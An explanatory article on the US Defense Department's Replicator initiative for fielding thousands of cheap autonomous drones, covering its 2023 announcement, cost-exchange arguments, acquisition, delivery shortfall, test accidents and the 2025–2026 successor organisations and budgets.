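# The Pentagon's Replicator initiative and mass attritable autonomous systems

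## The August 2023 announcement and the case for cheap mass

Replicator was an effort by the US Department of Defense to give its forces several thousand cheap autonomous machines within two years, to counter China's larger military. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced it in August 2023. By its deadline in August 2025 it had reportedly delivered hundreds of systems, and its work then passed to a new group under US Special Operations Command. How to judge that result depends on what Hicks promised at the start and what large numbers of cheap machines can do in a war over Taiwan.

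Hicks announced Replicator on 28 August 2023 at a National Defense Industrial Association conference in Washington. She set a target of "multiple thousands" of attritable autonomous systems, in multiple domains, within 18 to 24 months. Breaking Defense's *'Replicator' revealed* (2023) quotes her describing mass as China's biggest military advantage: "More ships. More missiles. More people." Hicks said the United States still benefited from platforms that are "large, exquisite, expensive, and few", but had moved too slowly towards ones that are "small, smart, cheap, and many". She did not say which systems the Pentagon would buy, and warned that it would be "cagey" about details, especially with Beijing.

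Hicks explained some of the method in a second speech on 6 September. According to the Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023), senior officials would clear obstacles for systems that the armed services were already developing. Replicator was not a "program of record", meaning an established acquisition programme with its own budget lines, and it would need no new money in fiscal 2024. Hicks also wanted the department to be able to reuse the method on other problems.

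*Move Fast and Scale*, an insiders' history that Hicks and her former speechwriter Aaron Sherman published in June 2026, gives two reasons for starting with drones. US Indo-Pacific Command, which would fight any war with China, had put them at the top of the list of things it wanted sooner. The services also had a record of neglecting them. Hicks had watched the Navy scale back a planned carrier-based strike drone, which ended up as a refuelling tanker. She kept the announcement secret from most of the Pentagon so that nobody could weaken it first, and made it before anyone had chosen any systems. This protected the target but left outsiders with very little to assess.

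### Attritable, autonomous, ADA2

"Attritable" comes from "attrition". The defence news site TWZ (2023) explained it as cheap enough to risk on a dangerous mission and capable enough to be useful there. An attritable aircraft may well return and fly again. The Air Force had begun to say "affordable mass" instead, because "attritable" suggested more willingness to lose the machines than commanders might have.

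Hicks later attached a rough price to the word. In the Department of Defense's *Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks Media Round Table*, a transcript from November 2023, she spoke of "tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars per unit" rather than millions, which excluded the Air Force's planned drone wingmen for fighter pilots. But Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, noted in written testimony to Congress that a military can lose even an expensive uncrewed aircraft with little regret, since nobody is aboard. He cited a large US surveillance drone that Iran shot down in 2019 (Clark, 2023). The definition also mattered for budgets. Hicks and Sherman recall that at the first senior meeting on Replicator, one service wanted a definition that would not conflict with its other modernisation plans.

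"Autonomous" is the looser term, and it helps to separate three abilities that people often run together:

- **Remote piloting.** A person steers the machine over a radio link. If jamming cuts the link, the machine is lost or falls back on a simple routine such as flying home. This is not autonomy, although the public often calls such drones autonomous.
- **Autonomous navigation.** The machine receives a destination or a search area and finds its own way. A person may still decide what it attacks, if it carries a weapon at all.
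- **Autonomous target selection.** Software picks out the object to strike, and the weapon engages it without a person approving that particular target.

A Replicator system had to do some tasks without step-by-step direction, and navigation was enough to qualify. The label "autonomous" alone does not indicate who chooses targets, which is covered by the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09.

Autonomy is also a matter of degree. Clark plotted it by how many things a machine has to control and how long it must do so without help. A land mine controls only its response to contact, and can do so for about 50 years. A driverless car has to control many more things, and in 2023 could manage only short trips in well-mapped places. Clark advised picking jobs that existing machines could already do. For instance, an Air Force drone might jam enemy radars rather than evade defences and deliver weapons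 by itself.

At the November round table, a reporter said a maker of autonomous boats had told him that 500 vessels could follow one another in formation "tomorrow", but that the complex cooperation everyone wanted was a long way off. Hicks agreed that the difficulty was largely software, and said the platform was mostly a "bus" for the technology it carried.

ADA2 stands for "all-domain attritable autonomous". The acronym plays on A2/AD, "anti-access/area denial", the military's term for the missiles, sensors and other defences China could use to keep US forces at a distance. In the September speech, Hicks gave several examples, most of them unlike the popular picture of an attack drone: solar-powered pods at sea packed with sensors, ground vehicles that carry supplies or scout ahead, satellites launched scores at a time, and groups of aircraft flying at many altitudes.

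### What the machines were for

The first aim was to disperse combat power. A force that depends on a few large ships and air bases is badly weakened by the loss of one. Hicks wanted systems that could work as a distributed network even with poor or no communications, and that could be produced nearer to the front.

Dispersal also complicates targeting. An enemy has to find more objects, some of which may be decoys or carry only a camera, then decide which ones matter and allocate weapons to them. Hicks said American mass would be "harder to plan for, harder to hit, harder to beat". Her clearest example was satellites, which would be so numerous that an enemy could not eliminate or degrade them all.

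The remaining aim was to impose costs on China. Hicks and Sherman describe attritable systems that could help "bend the cost curve to America's advantage". If China had to spend more to stop a drone than the United States spent to send it, a long exchange would favour the Americans.

Ukraine provided the most immediate evidence. TWZ reported that in the August speech Hicks named the Starlink satellite internet service, commercial satellite imagery and the Switchblade, a loitering munition, which flies over an area until it has a target, then destroys itself striking it. All three came from commercial or non-traditional companies. By November she was stressing pace and how often the Ukrainians had to adjust their tactics as the technology changed.

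Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told a House subcommittee in October 2023 that Ukraine was reportedly losing 10,000 drones a month and replacing them with cheap commercial ones. According to the transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Can It Work?* (2024), Representative Seth Moulton asked when Replicator would match Ukraine's capabilities. Scharre replied that it would not on any current timeline, even if it met all its goals. If Replicator's target of "multiple thousands" meant 3,000, Ukraine would lose as many in about nine days at the reported rate. The comparison is rough, since many of Ukraine's drones were small commercial models flying over a land front that their operators could drive to. Still, it shows how modest the American target was compared with the scale of drone use in a war already under way. Hicks and Sherman say in their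 defence that drone production in Ukraine, Russia and Iran had only begun to scale up in the summer of 2023.

### A cost-exchange example

The cost-exchange ratio is what a defender spends to stop an attack, divided by what the attacker spends to mount it. A ratio above 1 means the defender spends more. Hicks gave a price range for the attacking drones but no price for the Chinese interceptors that would be used against them, so the calculations below assume $1 million per interceptor for illustration.

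| Price of one drone | Ratio if one interceptor stops it | Ratio if it takes two |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 50 | 100 |
| $100,000 | 10 | 20 |
| $500,000 | 2 | 4 |

If each drone costs $100,000, the defender spends ten dollars for every dollar the attacker spends. This ratio is the simplest argument for cheap mass, but it leaves out most of what determines the outcome in practice.

Take range and launch first. A $100,000 drone that cannot reach the battle unaided needs an aircraft, a ship or a forward base. If that adds $400,000 per drone, the attacker's bill is $500,000 and the ratio drops from 10 to 2. Not every drone arrives, either. If half of them crash, lose their way or succumb to jamming before they draw a shot, the attacker pays for two drones per interceptor, and the ratio halves again to 1. Misses push the other way: a defender whose interceptors hit half the time fires two on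 average for each kill, which brings the ratio back to 2. In symbols, with *I* for the interceptor's price, *p* for its chance of hitting, *D* for the drone's price, *L* for the cost of launching it and *a* for the share of drones that arrive:

ratio = (*a* × *I*) ÷ (*p* × (*D* + *L*))

The defender may also have weapons cheaper than missiles. In written answers after the October hearing, Clark observed that guns can defeat uncrewed boats, and a burst of gunfire could bring the ratio below 1. The cost of the drones also includes storing, maintaining and updating them for years before any war. Clark warned that the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology and ran Replicator, had not addressed how it would support the new vehicles.

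The cost ratio's largest omission is the value of the target. A navy will gladly spend $1 million to stop a $100,000 drone from disabling a ship full of soldiers, and this is a good bargain even at ten times the drone's price. The navy is in trouble when it runs out of interceptors. The case for cheap mass therefore rests at least as much on using up the enemy's interceptors as on price, and it holds only if the drones are dangerous enough that the enemy has to shoot at them.

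### The October 2023 hearing

On 19 October, seven weeks after the announcement, a House Armed Services subcommittee heard testimony from Clark, Scharre and William Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute. The subcommittee's chairman, Mike Gallagher, said he wanted Replicator to work but complained that Congress, industry and the public still had no details.

Greenwalt thought the idea was "probably a pretty good" one, but that the Pentagon's own rules left the odds "pretty much stacked against success". Major programmes took an average of 11 years from their start to a first usable capability, and Greenwalt added almost eight years for getting the decision and money to start, which brought the total close to twenty. He said Replicator would fail unless it operated outside the normal acquisition and budget rules. Congress had already provided ways around those rules, including the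 "other transaction", a flexible type of contract that officials can sign in perhaps 30 days and that losing bidders cannot delay with protests. In Greenwalt's view, the department's older bureaucratic habits had made such tools ineffective.

Hicks answered in the Defense Innovation Unit's *Implementing the Department of Defense Replicator Initiative* that Replicator was about "leveraging authorities that Congress has already granted". At the November round table she added that she and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff could order barriers removed, and had already saved years on other programmes by doing so. Hicks and Greenwalt both thought the legal powers were sufficient, but Greenwalt doubted that the institution would use them at scale, and no statement could settle that in advance.

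Replicator's funding was also disputed. When Gallagher read the speech, he first thought that a crash programme should build more of the long-range missiles the Pacific already lacked. He feared that if Replicator had no new funds, the money would come from munitions. Clark called the concern valid but, when pressed to choose, would have given up a few missiles to get the drones started. Scharre would not, and suggested cutting ground forces or short-range combat aircraft instead. Hicks told reporters in November that the department would not take money from munitions critical to the fight. She said the money was already "in the programs" and came to less than 0.5 percent of the defence budget. Hicks and Sherman report that Gallagher, after a classified briefing, described Replicator as "moving in the right direction". Complaints about secrecy lasted longer. Hicks was still answering them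 in August 2024, when she told an industry audience that her department had given "nearly 40 Hill briefings" since the previous October, as Breaking Defense (2024) reported.

Clark had a more fundamental objection, to Replicator's purpose. China would be fighting close to home, he argued, and could put out targets more cheaply than the United States could hit them. Americans had used the cost-exchange argument to support cheap mass, but here it favored China. He thought the United States would keep losing a contest of mass against mass and needed to be unpredictable instead. Chinese planners study how US forces fit together and build weapons to break the links. Commanders could undermine that work by recombining many kinds of uncrewed systems in ways the planners had not foreseen. This required software to connect the systems, but Clark saw DIU buying vehicles and handing them to services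 that were poor at integrating with one another.

Hicks could partly answer Clark. In the August speech she had said that American strategy rarely relied on matching an enemy "ship for ship or shot for shot", and in November she said the operational goal was to create "dilemmas for China", with drones complementing missiles. She also pointed to Task Force 59, a Navy unit in the Middle East that was testing uncrewed systems with their users and developers together. Hicks and Clark were therefore closer on aims than the slogans suggest. Clark still had the stronger argument about integration in 2023, since Hicks could offer experiments and an intention but no finished system for controlling a mixed fleet.

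The witnesses also considered whether the announcement alone might deter Beijing. Clark thought it could reduce Chinese confidence for a while, provided that real systems followed. Within days of the speech, Chinese state television had run a programme on Replicator that included a hologram of Hicks.

### Pacific distances

Small drones suit Ukraine partly because the front is near, whereas Guam, the main American base in the western Pacific, is some 2,700 kilometres from Taiwan. Clark acknowledged that the uncrewed systems available in 2023 generally lacked the mix of speed, range and payload that crewed platforms have. Extra fuel and larger airframes would fix that, but would also make the systems too expensive to be attritable.

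There are two ways around the problem, and both came up at the hearing. One is to carry the drones most of the way. Hicks had said in September that larger aircraft could deploy them, and Greenwalt suggested P-8 patrol aircraft, C-130 transports, or a converted commercial aircraft serving as an "arsenal plane". He wanted work on these aircraft to begin at once. But they are few and expensive, and an enemy may be able to find them even if it cannot find a thousand drones in flight.

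The alternative is to put the drones in place beforehand. When Gallagher asked about doing this in southern Japan and the northern Philippines, Clark called the idea "very feasible" and named Luzon, Japan's Sakishima Islands and Taiwan itself. The nearest of the Sakishima Islands is about 110 kilometres from Taiwan, close enough for much cheaper drones to reach it. But the stockpiles would be within easy range of Chinese missiles, and using them would depend on the consent of governments in Tokyo, Manila or Taipei.

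Small machines have limits besides range. In his written answers, Clark doubted that small airborne drones could do much damage to large troop transports, and noted that an invader could sweep undersea systems as it would mines. He expected more from using air, surface and undersea systems together to slow the fleet and force it to switch on its defensive radars. The radar signals would then help US and allied forces aim long-range anti-ship missiles. Under that plan the missiles would still do most of the sinking, so cheap mass could not make up for a shortage of them.

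## Choosing, buying and delivering the systems, 2023 to August 2025

Hicks had promised how many systems Replicator would deliver before anyone had chosen which ones. Selection began in September 2023 and ran through two committees. The Deputy's Innovation Steering Group, which Hicks led with Admiral Christopher Grady, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made the decisions. A working group under Doug Beck, DIU's director, met monthly to prepare them. *Is Replicator Replicable?* (Haley, Harteveldt and Kessler, 2025) gives the fullest public account of the process, based on 29 interviews. The paper is friendly to the initiative and was written partly to advise DIU, and one of its authors had been special assistant to DIU's deputy director.

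### From a command's need to a contract

The Defense Innovation Unit published the first three steps in November 2023. The other two emerge from later accounts.

1. Indo-Pacific Command described the missions for which it wanted cheap autonomous systems.
2. The services nominated systems that they already had in development and that suited those missions.
3. Officials compared the nominees. The budget request for fiscal 2025 gave three tests: a system had to meet a need that a command had identified, be technically mature or nearly so, and have a path to large-scale production.
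4. Hicks and Grady chose, and the department looked for money, much of it in the services' own budgets.
5. The services signed most of the contracts, with DIU's help, and then had to train troops and maintain the machines.

The Pentagon normally starts with a formal requirement, which the Joint Staff can take two years to validate. Hicks skipped this step. When DIU later needed a requirement to get funding approved, it asked the Joint Staff for existing ones that matched what it was already buying. Haley and colleagues found that this practice is common and saw negligible risk in it for products that companies already sell. But writing a formal requirement also means specifying how far a weapon must fly, and range became a weak point of the systems Replicator chose.

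For its own purchases, DIU used a "commercial solutions opening". DIU posts a problem on its website, accepts proposals of five pages or fifteen slides for about ten days, hears pitches from the best bidders and negotiates for two or three months. In fiscal 2023 a heavy workload pushed the average above six months. The winner gets an "other transaction", the flexible contract discussed at the October 2023 hearing. This process works for goods that companies already make or nearly make, but would not work for a new fighter jet.

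DIU ran the effort but deliberately shared the work. Aditi Kumar, formerly its principal deputy director, said at the Brookings Institution's August 2025 panel *Replicator and Beyond* (2025) that the services led the buying, the commands worked out how to use the systems, and the Pentagon's research office handled testing. She argued that if DIU had done it all, nothing would have changed elsewhere in the Pentagon. The team also backed both products ready for mass production and new ones that might fail.

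Many of the chosen systems had been low priorities for military services that cared more about ships, jets and long-range artillery. A former official told Haley and colleagues that Replicator "turned those autonomy orphans into winners". The services resisted when they learned that they would be paying for much of Replicator, and Haley and colleagues describe this resistance as DIU's largest obstacle.

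### About $1 billion, on paper

Hicks said in March 2024 that Replicator would cost $1 billion, split evenly between fiscal 2024 and 2025, according to C4ISRNet's *Pentagon says 1 billion planned for first two years of Replicator* (2024).

Part of the first half depended on "reprogramming", which means moving money that Congress approved for something else. Large transfers need the consent of all four congressional defence committees. Stars and Stripes (2024) reported that the Pentagon sent them a classified request for $300 million, and Defense Daily's *Congress Considering DoD Reprogramming to Ramp Up, Accelerate Replicator* dates the request to 31 January.

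This $300 million is better counted as a fiscal 2024 request, though the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) assigns it to fiscal 2023. The Pentagon made the request four months into fiscal 2024 and counted the money towards "about $500 million for FY24" in its May 2024 announcement, *Deputy Secretary of Defense Hicks Announces First Tranche of Replicator Capabilities* (2024). It also told DefenseScoop that money in the fiscal 2024 appropriations "fully satisfied" the request, according to *Pentagon secures $500M for first tranche of Replicator systems* (2024). The 2023 label may reflect that the department initially hoped to use unspent money from that year, since Congress had not yet passed the 2024 defence budget in January.

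It is still unclear how much of Replicator's $500 million for fiscal 2024 came from the appropriations act. *DOD corrects Replicator inaccuracy, providing rare glimpse into budget decision process* (DiNardo, 2024) reported that the act provided $200 million and that the Pentagon was seeking the other $300 million through reprogramming. According to the May announcement, $300 million came from the act and the rest from other sources.

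For fiscal 2025 the department requested roughly the same amount, in classified budget lines. In August 2024, *Pentagon begins awarding contracts for next round of Replicator* (Albon 2024) described nearly $1 billion as secured for the two years, but Congress had still not passed the 2025 budget in January 2025. The $1 billion is therefore a reliable figure for what the department planned to spend, but less reliable for what it actually spent.

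### Mostly Switchblades

The Pentagon announced its choices in two batches, or "tranches", in May and November 2024. The public part of the list looks like this:

| System | Maker | Type | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchblade 600 | AeroVironment | Loitering munition | Precision strikes by ground troops |
| Altius-600 | Anduril | Loitering munition | Marine Corps strikes on targets out of sight |
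| Ghost-X | Anduril | Small rotor drone | Scouting and finding targets for Army companies |
| C-100 | Performance Drone Works | Small rotor drone | The same Army role as Ghost-X |
| Dive-LD | Anduril | Undersea vehicle | Not public; press reports name it, the Pentagon has not |
| Uncrewed boats | Several | Surface vessels | Various, depending on size and payload |
| Enterprise Test Vehicle | Four competing firms | Air vehicle prototype | Trying out parts and weapons for cheaper long-range strike |

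DIU's competition for the boats, opened in January 2024, drew more than a hundred applications. The first tranche also included some counter-drone equipment. The U.S. Department of Defense's November announcement, *Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks Announces Additional Replicator All-Domain Attritable Autonomous* (2024), mentions further classified systems, including low-cost long-range weapons.

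A congressional aide quoted in Air Force Times' *The Pentagon's 'Replicator' drone bonanza faces an uncertain future*, from January 2025, said the Pentagon planned to deliver 2,500 to 3,000 systems, over half of them Switchblade 600s. Dividing $1 billion by those totals gives $330,000 to $400,000 per system. That average includes boats and software, so it doesn't show the price of a single drone, but it fits the range Hicks gave in 2023.

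The Switchblade 600 was an easy choice for a team with a deadline. The Army already used it and wanted more, Ukraine had tested it in combat, and Kumar recalled that production was still in "single digits", which left plenty of room to grow. It was a much less obvious choice for the Pacific, because the 50-pound drone flies only a little more than 24 miles (39 kilometres), far too short a range to reach Taiwan even from the nearest of Japan's Sakishima Islands. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who led Indo-Pacific Command, said the likely answer was to put the drones on ships. He was also blunt about the difference in scale, saying "Well, Roger, we've got a couple of drones" after listing China's fighters, carriers and destroyers.

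The classified long-range weapons may have made up for some of this. Judging by the public list, though, the Pentagon favoured whatever industry could build soonest, and so chose a weapon that had worked well in a land war.

### Making different makers' drones work together

In November 2024 DIU also picked seven companies to supply software for Replicator. Some of it was for "collaborative autonomy", which lets machines divide a task among themselves, and some was for command and control, which lets a person direct and monitor them. The Pentagon wanted software that could coordinate hundreds or thousands of machines and keep working under jamming. The ultimate aim was swarming, in which machines coordinate on a mission without a human steering each one.

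Kumar admitted at the Brookings Institution panel that she had recognized this problem late. When Hicks said "multiple thousands", Kumar first thought about how to deliver more hardware. But a commander cannot do much with thousands of drones that have separate controls. Kumar saw a "step change" in difficulty at around 30 machines, and mixed groups are harder than groups of one model.

One reason is the number of connections between systems. If six makers each use their own message formats, 15 pairs of systems need connecting, and a change by one maker can break five of those connections. A common standard reduces the number to six, but somebody has to write the standard, get rival companies to follow it and test every update against it. Even then, two machines that can exchange messages may produce different answers about where a target is or which of them should go after it.

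T.S. Allen, an Army officer who directed Replicator 1 at DIU, said the team also had to spend about six months gathering the Pentagon's test results and operational data from scattered offices before developers could make good use of them.

DIU tried to buy software separately from hardware so that it could improve one without replacing the other and avoid depending on a single company. The drawback, according to Haley and colleagues, is that when a boat from one firm crashes while running another firm's software, each firm has a reason to blame the other. Companies that build complete systems argue that a single supplier is more reliable. They have an interest in saying so, but the 2025 boat tests gave their argument some support.

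Testing and updating were slow as well. Many American ranges share airspace with civilian aircraft, and rules against stray signals restrict jamming experiments. Once a system was in the field, company technicians had to install software updates on site because of security rules and limited bandwidth. Kumar said in December 2024 that Ukraine was updating its drones every three to four weeks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Replicator 'on Track' to Field Thousands of Cheap Drones Within Months*. Technicians travelling between Pacific bases would struggle to match that pace.

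### The delivery record

The Pentagon confirmed the first deliveries in May 2024, as reported in FLYING's *DOD Confirms First Batch of Replicator Drone Deliveries*. The Pentagon had already classified the quantities. Hicks said that August that Replicator was on track to field multiple thousands of systems by the end of August 2025. On 12 December, Kumar said it was on track to do so by July.

Pete Hegseth, who became defense secretary in January 2025, was more careful. Responsible Statecraft quotes his June testimony that Replicator had "made enormous strides towards delivering and fielding multiple thousands" of systems, which leaves open how close the program was to that number.

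On 21 August 2025, a few days before the deadline, Allen told the Brookings audience that his team had delivered "hundreds of drones" by the time he left. Thousands more were on contract and still in production. He counted this as "sort of mission accomplished", but Hicks had promised to field thousands by the deadline. If the aide's total was right, even 900 systems would have been at most 36 percent of the plan.

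The evidence for "hundreds" is weaker than its frequent repetition suggests. The Congressional Research Service attributes it to one former official and links to the Brookings event, and the Washington Times (2025) cites the Congressional Research Service. DefenseScoop's *DOD touts 'successful transition' for Replicator initiative* refers to several current and former officials but names only Allen for the figure. Allen had left about two months before the deadline, so his count was out of date when he gave it. The exact number remains classified. The Pentagon declined to give reporters a figure, though it could have corrected "hundreds" if it had reached thousands on time.

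### Explanations for the shortfall

Part of the explanation is that Hicks counted the 24 months from August 2023, but the Pentagon did not have its first year's money in place until May 2024. That left under 16 months to sign or amend contracts, expand production and deliver the systems. Officials seem to have learned from this, since they planned to start the 24 months for Replicator 2, the later counter-drone effort, only once Congress had provided funds.

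The Wall Street Journal put more of the blame on the products. Its September 2025 report, as summarised by Asia Times, described unreliable hardware, some unfinished systems, slow or costly production, and software that failed to coordinate drones from different manufacturers. Industry sources similarly complained to The Washington Times that DIU favoured newcomers whose products were still prototypes. Kumar defends the choice of new firms as a deliberate risk that may produce results later. That is reasonable for a development programme, but Hicks had also set a two-year delivery target, and money spent on unproven products could not be spent on ones ready for production.

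The best-documented failures happened at sea. On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing a drone boat out of a harbour in California when the drone boat suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers recovered him, and he declined medical attention. In a separate Navy test in July, a drone boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix the software, another drone boat hit it, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. The two drone boats in the July collision came from rival makers, Saronic and BlackSea.

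Reuters, which obtained videos of the collision, reported in August that both accidents came from a mix of human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and outside autonomy software. DIU then indefinitely paused a nearly $20 million software contract with L3Harris. Kumar said at Brookings that the department was "blowing up some boats" and that this is what testing is for. Early tests should produce failures, and two accidents are weak evidence of how reliable the boats would eventually become. It matters more that machines and software from different firms were still failing at basic coordination a month or two before the deadline.

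The American boats cost up to a few million dollars each, according to Reuters, partly because the Navy wanted them to move in swarms without human command. Ukraine's sea drones, which are mostly remote-controlled, cost about $250,000. The most expensive American boats were outside the price range that Hicks had given for attritable systems, and a commander would be more reluctant to risk one.

Politics may have contributed. One former official told The Washington Times that the Trump administration treated Replicator as "an extremely low priority" when it took office, and another said DIU had to buy drones itself to make up for the services buying fewer. Both had reasons to defend the programme, and nobody has published purchase figures that would test the second claim. There is stronger evidence for the technical problems, and Kumar was already calling software the hardest part before the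 change of government.

### Secrecy and the inspector general

Outsiders could not follow most of this as it happened. The Pentagon said it kept details secret to avoid helping China plan, but the secrecy was broad enough to confuse its own staff. In March 2024 a Navy budget official told reporters that his service's request included Replicator money, and the Navy then issued a correction. The same month DIU published a budget document showing a $67 million transfer to the services for Replicator, then deleted the passage. Officials told DiNardo that the number was wrong and that the information should have stayed internal anyway. Some executives whose companies held Replicator contracts said even they did not know the target.

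Some members of Congress had the same complaint despite the department's briefings, and appropriators kept asking for detailed updates after approving the money. The Congressional Research Service warned that the lack of information, "either in the classified or unclassified realms", could raise doubts about whether the Pentagon had analysed the costs and capabilities properly. The Pentagon had good reason to hide where drones were stationed, but it is harder to see what China would have gained from a rough delivery total after the deadline, especially since Hicks had publicly announced the target to impress Beijing.

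In July 2024 the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Project Announcement* (2024) opened an independent review of how effectively the services and DIU had selected systems to meet Indo-Pacific Command's needs. The resulting report, *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative's Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems' Ability* (2025), is dated 2 September 2025. It is classified, and the office has no redacted version available. As its title indicates, it covers the first tranche, which included the Switchblade 600. The Congressional Research Service still described the review as ongoing in January 2026, four months after the inspector general had finished it.

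### Did the Pentagon learn to buy differently?

Replicator's defenders say it should be judged by whether it gave the department a method it could use again, as well as by the number of drones delivered. Hicks had stated that goal from the start. Kumar thought that the Pentagon's problem with new technology lay more in its culture than in its budget or legal powers, and that a concrete task would force officials to deal with obstacles that general reform plans never reached. For example, many small suppliers had no cybersecurity framework, so the team created a process to help them set one up.

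Some evidence supports them. By November 2024 the department had considered more than 500 companies and awarded contracts to over 30, three-quarters of them from outside the traditional defence industry. Allen said the services had become comfortable with commercial solutions openings and with new suppliers. He expected the Navy to have probably the world's largest fleet of uncrewed surface vessels by the late 2020s. He also described an Army brigade commander who had no modern drones when he took over his unit and a year later counted Replicator drones among his most lethal weapons. The commander's staff then spent about an hour listing what still needed fixing. Allen said Replicator had taken many units from "zero to one", but that on land the military probably needed about ten times as much.

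The claim that Replicator had a wider influence is harder to test. In November 2025 Hegseth announced an overhaul of Pentagon buying built around "speed and volume", which included ending the requirements process that Hicks had bypassed. Beck welcomed it as taking the transformation "to the next level". But the war in Ukraine and years of complaints about slow procurement also created pressure for these changes, and Hegseth might well have made them without Replicator.

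The method may also be hard to repeat. Haley and colleagues found that DIU had no special legal powers. Its advantages were a short chain of command and the constant attention of the Pentagon's second most senior official, and they doubted that it could raise money from the services this way again on a large scale. Asked at Brookings about running fifty Replicators at once, Allen said that a deputy secretary does not have time to direct that many programmes and that few people in the department could manage them. He thought five or six might be possible within the services. By November 2025 Hicks had left office, Replicator 1 had moved to Special Operations Command, and The Washington Times reported that the new leadership appeared to have sidelined the steering group she had used to run Replicator.

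## From Replicator to an Autonomous Warfare Command, September 2025 to December 2026

In 2025 the Pentagon split Replicator between two organizations. Replicator 1, the drones Hicks had promised for the Pacific, went to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) under US Special Operations Command. Replicator 2, launched in September 2024 to defend against small drones, went to a new Army-led task force. Hegseth put both under a single manager in June 2026 and announced a four-star command for drones and robotics that September. Plans and budget requests grew enormously over these months, but there is much less public evidence about what troops received.

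### Where the two halves went

In August 2025 Allen said thousands of Replicator drones were on contract but still in production. Outsiders cannot tell how many have arrived since. Lieutenant General Steven Marks, who directs DAWG and is vice-commander of Special Operations Command, told an industry conference in September 2026 that "all of our systems are all classified", according to Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’*. Replicator's leaders, by contrast, had named the Switchblade and several other systems.

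Officials have described DAWG's role only in general terms. Jules Hurst, the acting Pentagon comptroller, called it a "pathfinder" whose staff test drones and control software alongside the companies that make them. In a briefing covered in DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*, he said many of the resulting programmes would then belong to the services. DIU played a similar role under Replicator.

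In an August 2025 memo reproduced by Small Wars Journal, Hegseth ordered the Army to close the existing joint office for countering small drones and set up Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which reports to the deputy defense secretary. The task force combines Replicator 2 with other counter-drone programmes, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Army to lead Joint Interagency Task Force 401*. It announced its first purchase on 11 January 2026, more than fifteen months after Replicator 2 began.

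In April 2026 the inspector general opened a review of whether the services were following the task force's guidance on testing, buying and using counter-drone systems. The Department of Defense's *Evaluation of the Interoperability of DoW Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) announced on 8 June that the review would instead examine whether those systems work together. Replicator 1 had run into interoperability problems with its boats.

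On 29 June Hegseth brought the two halves back together by placing DAWG and Task Force 401 under a portfolio manager for unmanned systems. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Pentagon's New Drone Czar*, the manager can set common technical standards, direct the services' contracting offices, influence their budgets and stop the fielding of any system that is not ready for production. Hicks and Grady had needed to settle such matters with the services case by case. In the Department of Defense memo *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, Hegseth admitted that the United States "has been slow to field these capabilities at scale", the problem Hicks had announced Replicator to fix almost three years earlier. By early August Hegseth had not named anyone to the post.

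### The fiscal 2027 request

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $54.6 billion for DAWG in fiscal 2027, about 242 times the $225.9 million DAWG had received for 2026.

Part of that jump reflects a change in bookkeeping. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that $53.6 billion of the request was for "all unmanned efforts", including maintenance and training, which the department was consolidating for the first time. DefenseScoop reported that the department had asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and another $3.1 billion for counter-drone equipment for 2026. The 2027 request included roughly $74 billion for all drone and counter-drone spending, which Inside Unmanned Systems calculated was about triple what Congress had enacted for 2026. That increase is still very large, and it is a better guide to the Pentagon's ambitions than DAWG's own figure.

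Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, breaks down the $53.6 billion:

| Purpose | Requested | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems | $16.9 billion | 32% |
| Counter-drone systems | $14.4 billion | 27% |
| Supplying forces under attack ("contested logistics") | $13.5 billion | 25% |
| Collaborative autonomy | $4.5 billion | 8% |
| Institutional systems and personnel | $4.3 billion | 8% |

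Less than a third of the money was for the machines themselves. Clark had warned in 2023 that DIU was buying vehicles without planning how to support them, and the large sum for logistics suggests that the Pentagon had come to agree. Software for coordinating groups of drones would have received more than four times the $1 billion that Hicks planned to spend on all of Replicator over two years.

The department requested the money as research and development funding, although much of it was for equipment. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helps the Joint Chiefs of Staff plan budgets, said this suited drones because the Pentagon would keep changing models rather than settle on one design and "procure it forever". DAWG would have up to five years to spend the $53.6 billion. The Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that DAWG would spend more in the early years and less later, to keep factories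 open without making too many drones.

### Drone Dominance

Alongside DAWG, the Pentagon has a programme called Drone Dominance for buying small attack drones in bulk. Oliverio also uses that name for the whole $53.6 billion request. In December 2025 the Army announced that $1 billion would pay for about 340,000 small drones over two years. It expected to deliver tens of thousands in 2026 and hundreds of thousands by 2027.

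Hegseth was more ambitious in October 2026, telling an Army conference that the department would be dealing with "hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year" and millions in later years. That is hard to reconcile with the Army's schedule unless he meant drones on order. Neither figure is a count of drones that units have received, and Replicator's record is a good reason to wait for that count.

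The Army's plan comes to about $2,900 per drone, compared with an average of $330,000 to $400,000 per system under Replicator. The $16.9 billion in the 2027 request would buy about 42,000 to 51,000 systems at Replicator's average price, or more than five million at the Army's. Hegseth's "millions" are therefore plausible only if most of the drones are very small. Such drones would be useful to infantry, but they almost certainly could not cross the distances that made the Pacific so difficult for Replicator.

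### Cheap drones in the Iran war

In the 2026 war with Iran, which the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury, US forces used LUCAS, a long-range one-way attack drone modelled on Iran's Shahed. US Central Command had sent the drones to the Middle East in December 2025. Each costs about $35,000, roughly a tenth of the average Replicator system, so LUCAS comes much closer to the large numbers of cheap systems that Hicks described.

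The American military has used LUCAS in combat, which ends the doubt about whether it would ever field such a weapon. But whether LUCAS was good value depends on how many of the drones got through, what they hit and what Iran spent on stopping the rest.

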